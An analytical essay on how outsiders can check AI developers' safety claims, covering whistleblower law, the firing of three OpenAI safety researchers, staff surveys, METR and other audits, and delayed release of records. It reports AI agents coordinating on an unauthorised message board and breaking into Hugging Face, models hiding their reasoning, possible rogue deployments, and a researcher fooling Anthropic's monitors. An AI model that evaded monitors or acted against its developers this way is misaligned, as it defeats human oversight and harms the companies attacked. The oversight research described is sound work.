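California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or using a contract to prevent such reports. The danger must arise from a "catastrophic risk," which broadly means a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported the problem monthly updates.

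Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May 2025. He argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI workers from going to the federal government, including Congress (Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). The bill has cosponsors from both parties and the support of 22 whistleblower and AI groups, but by June 2026 it had not moved past referral to a Senate committee (Legisletter, *S. 1792*).

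| Rule or proposal | Whom it covers | What they could disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in any industry | Information they reasonably believe shows a breach of the law | Government agencies, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, a supervisor, or a colleague in a similar role with authority to investigate |
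| Federal bill (not yet law) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or security lapses that could let someone steal the technology | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
| "Right to Warn" letter (a request to companies) | Current and former employees | Concerns about risks | The board, regulators, an independent expert body and, within limits, the public |

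A product engineer who happens to notice a catastrophic risk falls outside SB 53's protection, although the general law may help if the company has broken a rule. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects someone who goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR. These laws can therefore bring evidence to officials, but it helps outsiders judge a company in retrospect only if officials act on it and publish what they find.

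### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face break-in. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Balesni had also worked on the investigation and that Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

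OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust." It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A spokesperson alleged a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three's contributions to safety and denied that OpenAI dismisses people for raising concerns. The company didn't directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

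The researchers replied on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, published by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking a story to The Information about new model designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor, and said the article had undermined their own work. They also gave separate accounts of what each had done:

- Korbak posted that OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
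- Wang said OpenAI had cited her access to an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning open to human monitoring. The letter describes him as coordinating with board members and executives, and removing sensitive details before he shared anything.

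More details came out later in October. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. The company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert, which they deny. It had some reason to worry about security, because police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

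Disappearing messages look suspicious, but many people use them out of habit. They also destroy the evidence that might have cleared the researchers.

The two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time." Korbak could have followed his team's working norms and still broken a written rule. OpenAI could also have found a real breach and punished it more harshly because of who committed it.

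Outsiders can't tell what information the three shared, which rules applied, or whether Balesni's superiors knew as much as he believed. The best evidence of retaliation would be that colleagues who handled information the same way but raised no concerns kept their jobs. Only OpenAI has the records to make that comparison. OpenAI's vagueness is weak evidence against it, because employers have ordinary legal reasons not to discuss a dismissal and can't describe a leaked secret without repeating it. The researchers would have the same problem if they tried to clear their names by publishing what they had shared.

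In October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. OpenAI had fired researchers for alleged leaking before. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that one of two people it fired in 2024 was Leopold Aschenbrenner. According to thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, the main official reason was that he had shared a planning document outside the company, but he says OpenAI told him he would have received just a warning if he hadn't also written a memo about poor security. His firing resembles the later dispute, although the resemblance depends largely on his own account.

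Korbak and his co-signers also wrote that OpenAI's handling of the firings had left former colleagues "afraid to speak." People who have just lost their jobs have a motive to say this, but they also knew those colleagues well. If they are right, few current employees will confirm it under their own names, so the lack of confirmation is only weak evidence against their claim. Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for pacing the development of frontier AI. If far fewer would sign something similar now, that would support the claim, though some might have changed their minds.

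### How speakers differ from everyone else

People who resign in protest are almost by definition unhappier than those who stay. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on publishing research about the risks of advanced AI, and that its communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. He may well have been right, but colleagues who found the same process reasonable had no reason to resign or call a reporter. When the researcher Tom Cunningham left and accused OpenAI of silencing research, the company denied it and said it had expanded its economic research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

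Money also affects who speaks. Employees with a large stake in their company lose money if a scandal lowers its value, so they have a reason to stay quiet even when no contract forbids criticism. Critics are therefore more likely to be people who have sold their shares, never had many, or care unusually little about what they are worth. Former employees who have joined a competitor have less to lose by speaking and may benefit from it.

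People with more to lose can speak anonymously, but readers then can't check their motives or how much they were in a position to know. Readers also can't tell how many people spoke. If three newspapers each cite five unnamed employees, there may be 15 sources or only five.

These differences can make a company look better or worse than it is. Confidentiality covers good news too, so an employee who thinks the safety tests are excellent may be unable to describe them, and without details, "our testing is very thorough" sounds like public relations. Delays by OpenAI's safety committee became public only because Zico Kolter testified in court. Companies can also choose which employees may give interviews, and they seldom choose worried ones.

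Executives hear some concerns that their companies don't disclose. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites *The New York Times*, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. OpenAI's August answer to an earlier letter from Representative Greg Casar didn't mention the warnings, so someone reading only that answer wouldn't have known that anyone had foreseen the problem.

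### Two dozen unnamed sources

Mills (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning. Several employees at leading companies felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

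An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed a recent model's training to improve security. Neither spokesperson disputed that staff are worried or estimated how many are.

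This is good evidence that serious concern exists inside both companies. Two dozen people are unlikely to have invented the same debate, and they disagreed with each other. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. It is much weaker evidence that "many" employees share the concern. The two companies employ thousands of people, and some of the sources worked at neither. Those who did work there were partly describing their colleagues' views.

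Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 300 of them are worried, and 8% of the worried ones talk to a reporter. The reporter then has 24 worried sources. The reporter would also have 24 if 800 employees were worried and fear of dismissal cut the share who talk from 8% to 3%. Readers therefore can't tell from the number of sources whether a minority of employees or most of them are worried. If the October dismissals did frighten OpenAI's staff, the same number of sources would now represent more worried people than before.

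At least 394 OpenAI employees were willing to support pacing publicly, since that many signed a petition for it. The petition doesn't show why others didn't sign. They may have disagreed, been afraid or never opened the email.

### Asking everyone

The obvious remedy is an anonymous survey of all staff, with a published response rate. Without revealing technical secrets, contented and worried employees alike could say freely whether they trust the company's safety decisions, or whether they have kept a concern to themselves for fear of the consequences.

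Suppose 600 of the 1,000 employees respond and 180 of them, or 30%, say they have withheld a safety concern out of fear. Since the other 400 could have answered either way, the true share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. If 900 respond and 30% say the same, the range narrows to between 27% and 37%. If the company published only the 30%, readers couldn't tell which range applied. Repeating the question every year would also show whether an event such as the 2026 dismissals had made people more afraid.

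Employees won't answer honestly if they think their managers can identify them, which is a real danger on a safety team of ten. Survey researchers use a method called randomised response to protect them. Each employee privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Nobody else can then tell whether an individual "yes" is the truth or the result of the coin toss. If 65% of answers are "yes," about 50 points come from the employees who tossed heads. The other 15 points come from the half who told the truth, so the true share is about 30%. The method makes the estimate less precise, and with 900 respondents the coin tosses alone add a margin of error of between five and six points.

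The US government has for years run a broad employee survey, the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey, which had a reported response rate of 41% in 2024. No leading AI developer appears to publish a comparable survey about its own safety practices. Such a survey would be more credible if an outside organisation ran it and the company agreed in advance to publish the results, since a company that saw them first might release only the years with favourable results.

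The survey should also include people who left during the previous year. If worried employees tend to resign, the remaining staff will seem increasingly content even if nothing at the company has improved. Even a perfect survey would measure only what employees believe, and they can be too optimistic or too pessimistic about their company. Staff who own shares also have an incentive to answer favorably, even anonymously, because they know that investors will read the results.

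## Can an auditor with confidential access correct the record?

An anonymous survey can collect what employees believe about their company's safety work, but checking those beliefs requires reading the company's files and testing its models. A trusted auditor is an outside party that sees confidential evidence and publishes conclusions from it. Most readers never see that evidence, so they must decide how far to trust the auditor, as donors did when Giving What We Can's reviewers read a grantmaker's private files. Their decision depends largely on the terms the auditor works under.

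### From contract to published report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic then asked METR to check the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes an unusually full account of how such an audit works.

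The auditor and the developer first agree on what the auditor will examine, see and publish. METR and Anthropic had a mutual non-disclosure agreement that allowed Anthropic to read METR's review before publication. METR understood that Anthropic would use this right only to catch leaks of confidential information, not to approve conclusions, but this understanding was informal.

The auditor, a small team at METR, read the unredacted report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier tests. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

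Next, the auditor forms a view privately and debates it with the company. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor problems with Anthropic's report. After METR and Anthropic revised their documents, three significant and nine minor problems remained.

One of these exchanges corrected a factual claim. Anthropic had answered on the checklist that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This matters because a model that is penalized for writing down a bad plan may learn to stop writing it down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider who read only the published version probably would not have known to ask for those details.

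The two sides also have to agree on what to redact. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on how much Anthropic had redacted and why, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they mattered to any of METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions small and justified. It asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted evidence about how much more capable the newer models were, and Anthropic described the kind of evidence it had shared with METR but left out the figures. METR couldn't directly verify some of those figures.

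METR then published its review, which agreed that the risk was low but disputed some of the reasoning. Anthropic made no changes to the review. Readers usually can't tell whether a blacked-out passage hides a trade secret or something embarrassing, but in this case someone outside the company had read the passages and could tell them.

### Three audits compared

In May 2026 METR published a broader study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It covers AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly resistant to the companies' security measures.

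METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) followed in August and examined the break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, on contract to METR, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

| | Review of Anthropic's report (October 2025) | Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | Hugging Face investigation (August 2026) |
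|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's own case that two models posed little risk of sabotage | Risks from internal AI agents at four companies | Seven questions about the agents, within dates that OpenAI set |
| Access | Unredacted report, internal documents, written and spoken answers from staff | Each company's most capable internal models with their raw reasoning, and private information on use and monitoring | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, conversations with nine researchers |
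| Payment | Not stated | Not stated | No fee, but about $400,000 in free computing credits |
| Power to redact | Anthropic could review METR's text | Each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the broad scope and terms |
| Right to publish | After Anthropic's review | Without any company's approval | After OpenAI's redactions and feedback |

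METR says its standard policy is to refuse a fee but accept free credits, so it probably worked on similar terms in the other two cases.

METR had the most freedom to publish with the May report. The companies saw a draft a week in advance, as a courtesy, and METR made only minor changes in response. But each company had already decided which parts of its private information METR could use.

The August investigation was deeper but much narrower. Six of its seven questions resembled ones METR had earlier proposed for any investigation of this kind, and OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test itself had encouraged the bad behaviour. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how good its own investigation was, how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. Almost all the transcripts came from one week in July. METR's report is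 therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it provides very little evidence on whether OpenAI should have acted on the signs its staff noticed in May and June.

An investigation with a narrow scope can mislead readers even if the company redacts nothing. Readers who hear that independent investigators examined the incident may assume that they also examined the company's handling of it.

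OpenAI gave METR more access as the work went on. It first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it a broader set that covered most of the agents on the message board. METR says this greatly strengthened the report. But OpenAI could have refused, and METR would then have had to publish a weaker report or none.

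The investigators could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and cut off access even for its own researchers. There was also more text than three people could read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol is an OpenAI model, and copies of it made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, a conflict of interest that would normally disqualify a human auditor. METR found that Sol often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR noticed no specific case of Sol lying, but acknowledged that it couldn't rule this out.

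### What a redaction summary tells a reader

METR begins these newer reports with a redaction summary statement, a short notice saying whether the company removed anything important to METR's conclusions. According to the August notice, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions."

Readers can infer from this that METR believes the published evidence and the marked gaps account for everything that mattered to its conclusions. This is useful information that readers can't get from a scorecard based on company websites.

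The company may still have removed a lot. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only 30 verbatim, so METR paraphrased some of the others. In the May report, companies removed what METR calls "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims. METR didn't flag these cuts individually because it judged that they weren't highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, though it acknowledged that this was subjective. The missing details might have been important to someone studying a different question, such as how well one of the four companies supervises its agents.

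The notice also covers only material that METR saw and then had to leave out. If a company never shows METR a damaging document, the notice will not show that anything is missing. METR's checklist and employee interviews are both defences against this. With the checklist, a company that hides something relevant may have to give a false answer in writing.

Some of METR's notices report important redactions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR told readers that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

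This notice makes the clean ones more believable, because a statement that nothing important was missing would carry no information if METR always made it. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions from it. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessment has raised fears that companies are close to having AI build better AI by itself, and some people in the field are calling for regulation. They are relying on an auditor's interpretation of evidence they can't check.

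### Who left before the end?

METR let companies withdraw from the Frontier Risk Report without the public learning that they had taken part. A company could do this for any reason until it approved the release of its private information. METR wrote a private report for each participant before that stage, so a company could apparently read METR's assessment of it before deciding whether to stay.

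Silent exits cause survivorship bias if companies with something to hide are more likely to leave. Imagine that 100 companies join an audit and 30 of them have a serious safety problem. Half of those 30 leave, along with a tenth of the other 70.

| | Serious problem | No serious problem | Total | Share with a serious problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 30 | 70 | 100 | 30% |
| Left silently | 15 | 7 | 22 | 68% |
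| Stayed | 15 | 63 | 78 | 19% |

An auditor who examined the remaining 78 companies perfectly and reported every problem would find a rate of 19%. A reader who applied that rate to the whole industry would underestimate the problem by more than a third.

Publishing the number of departures would help. A reader who knew that 22 companies had left could calculate that between 15% and 37% of the original 100 had a serious problem, depending on whether none or all of the 22 did. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so if METR announced that one had left, journalists would soon work out which.

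METR names the four companies that took part, but its summary of the report doesn't include whether a fifth joined and left. Even if nobody had left, METR couldn't easily say so. If it announced "no departures" this time, omitting that announcement next time would reveal that a company had left, so a promise to keep departures confidential also has to prevent METR from announcing that there were none. METR's redaction notice doesn't settle whether a company left either, because it refers to "participating companies."

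A company's absence from the May report doesn't prove that it withdrew. METR's home page now lists Amazon, which isn't in the report, among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments. But the page gives no date, and Amazon may have joined another round that METR had tentatively planned for late 2026.

The case for a silent exit is that some companies wouldn't join without one. If those companies would otherwise have refused at the start, the auditor ends up with the same sample, and the public has lost little. METR may also have learned something from a company before it left. But a company that refuses at the start has to decide before it knows what the auditor will find, and outsiders can ask it why it refused. The option also affects companies that never use it, because an auditor who knows that a participant can leave unnoticed has a reason to be accommodating about everything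 else.

### METR's admissions

METR acknowledged this pressure in the May report, writing that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that this influenced both the offer of a silent exit and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment.

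In August METR added that if the Hugging Face investigation went badly for OpenAI, other developers might decide never to invite outsiders in after an incident. METR wrote that this concern had affected its judgement calls while drafting, editing and redacting. It also edited emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback.

One reader commented on the May report that this might be its most important passage and that METR was describing the limits of any voluntary audit: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

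METR responds that it stands by its claims and conclusions despite these trade-offs. In August it limited that assurance to the questions in scope. Its position is close to its critic's, since it also wrote that the May pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose.

METR describes leaving out unflattering claims that it couldn't defend, which is ordinary good practice, but it doesn't mention a similar rule for weak claims that flattered a company. If METR cut unflattering claims more readily, the reports are somewhat too favorable to the companies. The main conclusions are probably more reliable than the details. METR would find it much harder to justify softening them, and they were already unflattering, since METR told four major AI companies that their agents could plausibly go rogue on a small scale.

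Summaries of a report also tend to drop its caveats. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a short update for its supporters, calls the Frontier Risk Report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risks to date. That may well be true, but the update doesn't mention the silent exit or the companies' power to redact.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Nobody has measured how far dependence on AI companies affects AI auditors, but economists have measured how dependence on clients affects pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report the results to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own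 auditor.

The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group carried on as before. For the other, they changed the auditors' incentives in several ways:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't shop around for a lenient one.
- A common pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent technicians revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audits and repeated the measurements.
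- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in their smoke. The technicians found that 59% did. So auditors passed 93 of every 100 plants, and at least 52 of those passes (56%) were false. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

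Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the honesty of particular firms. Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected honest reports to reach the regulator.

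The experiment shows how wrong a whole system of audits can be while each report looks normal. It can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. It also doesn't imply that AI auditors invent their findings. Gujarat's auditors were commercial firms competing on price for routine work that hardly anyone read, whereas METR is a nonprofit whose reputation would suffer badly if it published a false result.

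### Which of these protections do AI audits have?

Auditors in Gujarat were assigned at random, but AI developers decide which auditors to admit, and sometimes which people. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that OpenAI has to approve each member of the Transluce team for their current work together, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. There are good reasons for such checks, and assigning auditors at random would be hard with so few qualified teams. But a developer that expected a harsh verdict from one auditor could choose another.

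METR's payment arrangement is better than the old one in Gujarat, because METR took no fee from OpenAI, and Transluce isn't taking one either. But auditors still depend on the companies for access. A donor could cover the $400,000 in free credits but couldn't supply the transcripts of OpenAI's agents, so a common pool of money would solve only part of the problem. To make auditors properly independent, a law or binding contract would have to guarantee access that the company couldn't withdraw after an unwelcome finding.

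Confidential audits are rarely re-checked. METR checked the evidence OpenAI gave it by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. But no second team has repeated METR's analysis, and the four organisations now working at OpenAI are looking at different things, so they can't easily catch one another's mistakes.

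A second team would also struggle to tell whether the first was wrong. Gujarat's technicians could compare an instrument's reading with a legal limit. With no such test for whether an AI agent could "plausibly" have started a rogue deployment, two careful auditors could read the same files and disagree. Re-checks would work better for narrower questions, such as how often a company's monitoring software catches a planted violation.

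A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's planning notes. An Anthropic employee initiated the exercise separately from the May report, though METR drew on its findings there. Another team could repeat the exercise and compare results.

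### Secrets on both sides

Auditors also have secrets to keep from companies, such as the questions in their safety tests. METR planned to interview employees who hadn't read their employer's answers, which required keeping those answers from them. An auditor who works on the company's premises and uses its computers will find it harder to keep anything private.

Companies have reason to worry about what happens to the information they share with an auditor. METR disclosed in August that it had two notable security incidents earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole an API key, a credential that lets software use an online service. An auditor that works with several competing developers is an attractive target for thieves. It also has to make sure that what it learns at one company doesn't reach another through its staff.

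When a company and its auditor both keep secrets, the public can't fully check either. Readers may see a model's score without the questions, or an auditor's conclusion without the evidence. If the auditor thinks a redaction is unjustified, neither side can prove its case without publishing the passage. Unclear rules on sharing also put employees who deal with auditors in a difficult position, as the dispute over Tomek Korbak's dismissal suggests.

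A third party that sees everything could settle such disputes. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, and can bring it disagreements over access or redactions. The committee has some independence from the company's management, but it is part of the organisation being examined. A government regulator would be more independent, though the public might learn no more than it does now.

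### Proposed standards

Several groups want auditors to work under common rules instead of negotiating each contract separately. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions. It covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). METR staff contributed to the standard. Transluce has promised to describe its conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, so readers can compare them with the conditions of other audits that use the standard.

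Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has proposed that auditors test specific claims. Under its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a developer would state what it believes about its model's safety, and the auditor would try to verify or falsify it. This makes it harder for a company to pass an audit with vague assurances, but still leaves it some room to choose claims that it expects the auditor to verify. Apollo warns that audits may achieve little if auditors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on what a company decides to build.

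The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in its 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing*. The levels run from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that would work even against a company trying to deceive the auditor. The scale could stop readers from treating all audits as equally thorough. None of METR's three engagements comes close to the top level. METR relied partly on answers from Anthropic that it couldn't verify and on data that OpenAI staff had collected.

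These standards are voluntary. A company that dislikes one can work with an auditor who doesn't use it, or with no auditor, so for now the standards mainly make weak terms easier to spot.

### OpenAI's promise of "employee-like access"

In September 2026, while the Hugging Face incident was still causing alarm, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. The two companies have since taken different approaches.

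Anthropic started first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its findings. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto publication, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

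Those terms are hard to reconcile with METR's assessment three weeks later. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that assessment, and it removed most of the best evidence. METR may have carried out the assessment under a separate agreement. Either way, better access doesn't guarantee a fuller public record. An auditor that sees more confidential information usually has more it can't publish, so the gap between its knowledge and the public record may grow.

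OpenAI named its evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected their published terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), a generally approving but critical essay.

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with restricted contact with employees |
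| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); a test of its monitoring is also planned | The first phase covers one training run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, and no published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

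Transluce, which has no obvious reason to understate the access OpenAI gave it, wrote that this access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also thought that only two of the four were really allowed to talk to employees. Mowshowitz considers it plausible that the programme meets a pledge OpenAI made in a White House accord, but not that it meets Altman's pledge.

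OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

Under the agreement described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo can't publish anything it learns in conversation with OpenAI staff unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. This gives management control over testimony that might contradict it. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The paper calls the right to explain such conditions "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

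The ban on publishing results about internal models is more damaging. OpenAI's unreleased models are likely to be the ones that worry its staff most, and an agent can break into another company's systems before it is released. Transluce will test at least one such model, but the public will learn only about the released ones. Its report could therefore be accurate and reassuring even if its private findings were worrying. Transluce can tell readers that a restriction affected its conclusions, but probably not whether it made them more or less reassuring.

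By early December 2026, OpenAI hadn't given outsiders the access that Altman described, but it still could. Transluce expects broader and deeper access for a follow-up in early 2027, although the two organizations haven't settled the details. Before that, Transluce is due to report which of its requests for further access OpenAI granted and which it refused. Transluce's six weeks on site should end in January.

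## Can sealed records and delayed release correct it?

OpenAI won't let Transluce publish results about its internal models, but the secrets this protects will probably matter much less in a few years. With delayed release, an organisation preserves evidence now under a rule that makes it public later. If it adopts the rule before anyone knows how things will turn out, the release will cover both good and bad results.

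### Choosing when to open a record

A fixed-date rule makes a record public after a set number of years. An event-based rule makes it public after a specified event, such as a developer fixing a vulnerability or a funder's lobbying campaign ending. A third design gives the full record to a regulator and a reduced version to the public. The best design for a record depends on why it is secret and whether that reason fades with time.

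| Reason for secrecy | Does it fade? | Most suitable design |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Usually, and quickly in a fast-moving industry | Fixed date |
| Tactical sensitivity, such as plans that opponents could exploit | Yes, once the campaign or negotiation is over | Event |
| A weakness in one AI model | Yes, once the developer fixes or withdraws the model | Event, with a final deadline |
| A general method of causing harm, such as a recipe for a pathogen | Perhaps never | Full record for a regulator |
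| Medical and personnel matters | Slowly, if at all | Full record for a regulator, or release without names |
| Fear of lawsuits | Yes, once the time limit for suing has passed | Fixed date |
| Legal privilege | No, unless the client gives it up | None |

Event-based rules fail if the event never happens. A developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so a weakness in it may stay exploitable as long as anyone runs it. The organisation may also control the event, as Open Philanthropy did under its 2016 policy on sensitive grants.

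Exceptions can bring back the bias that delayed release is meant to remove. In the earlier example of 100 projects, the public saw 36 of the 40 successes and 18 of the 60 failures. Suppose the funders later had to release the hidden files but could request extensions, and they got extensions for half of the 42 hidden failures and none of the four hidden successes. The public would then see 40 successes and 39 failures, for an apparent success rate of 51% instead of the true 40%.

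### What happened when the Federal Reserve opened its transcripts

The best evidence on how a release rule affects discussion comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Staff had taped meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, while the Fed was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the rule to new ones.

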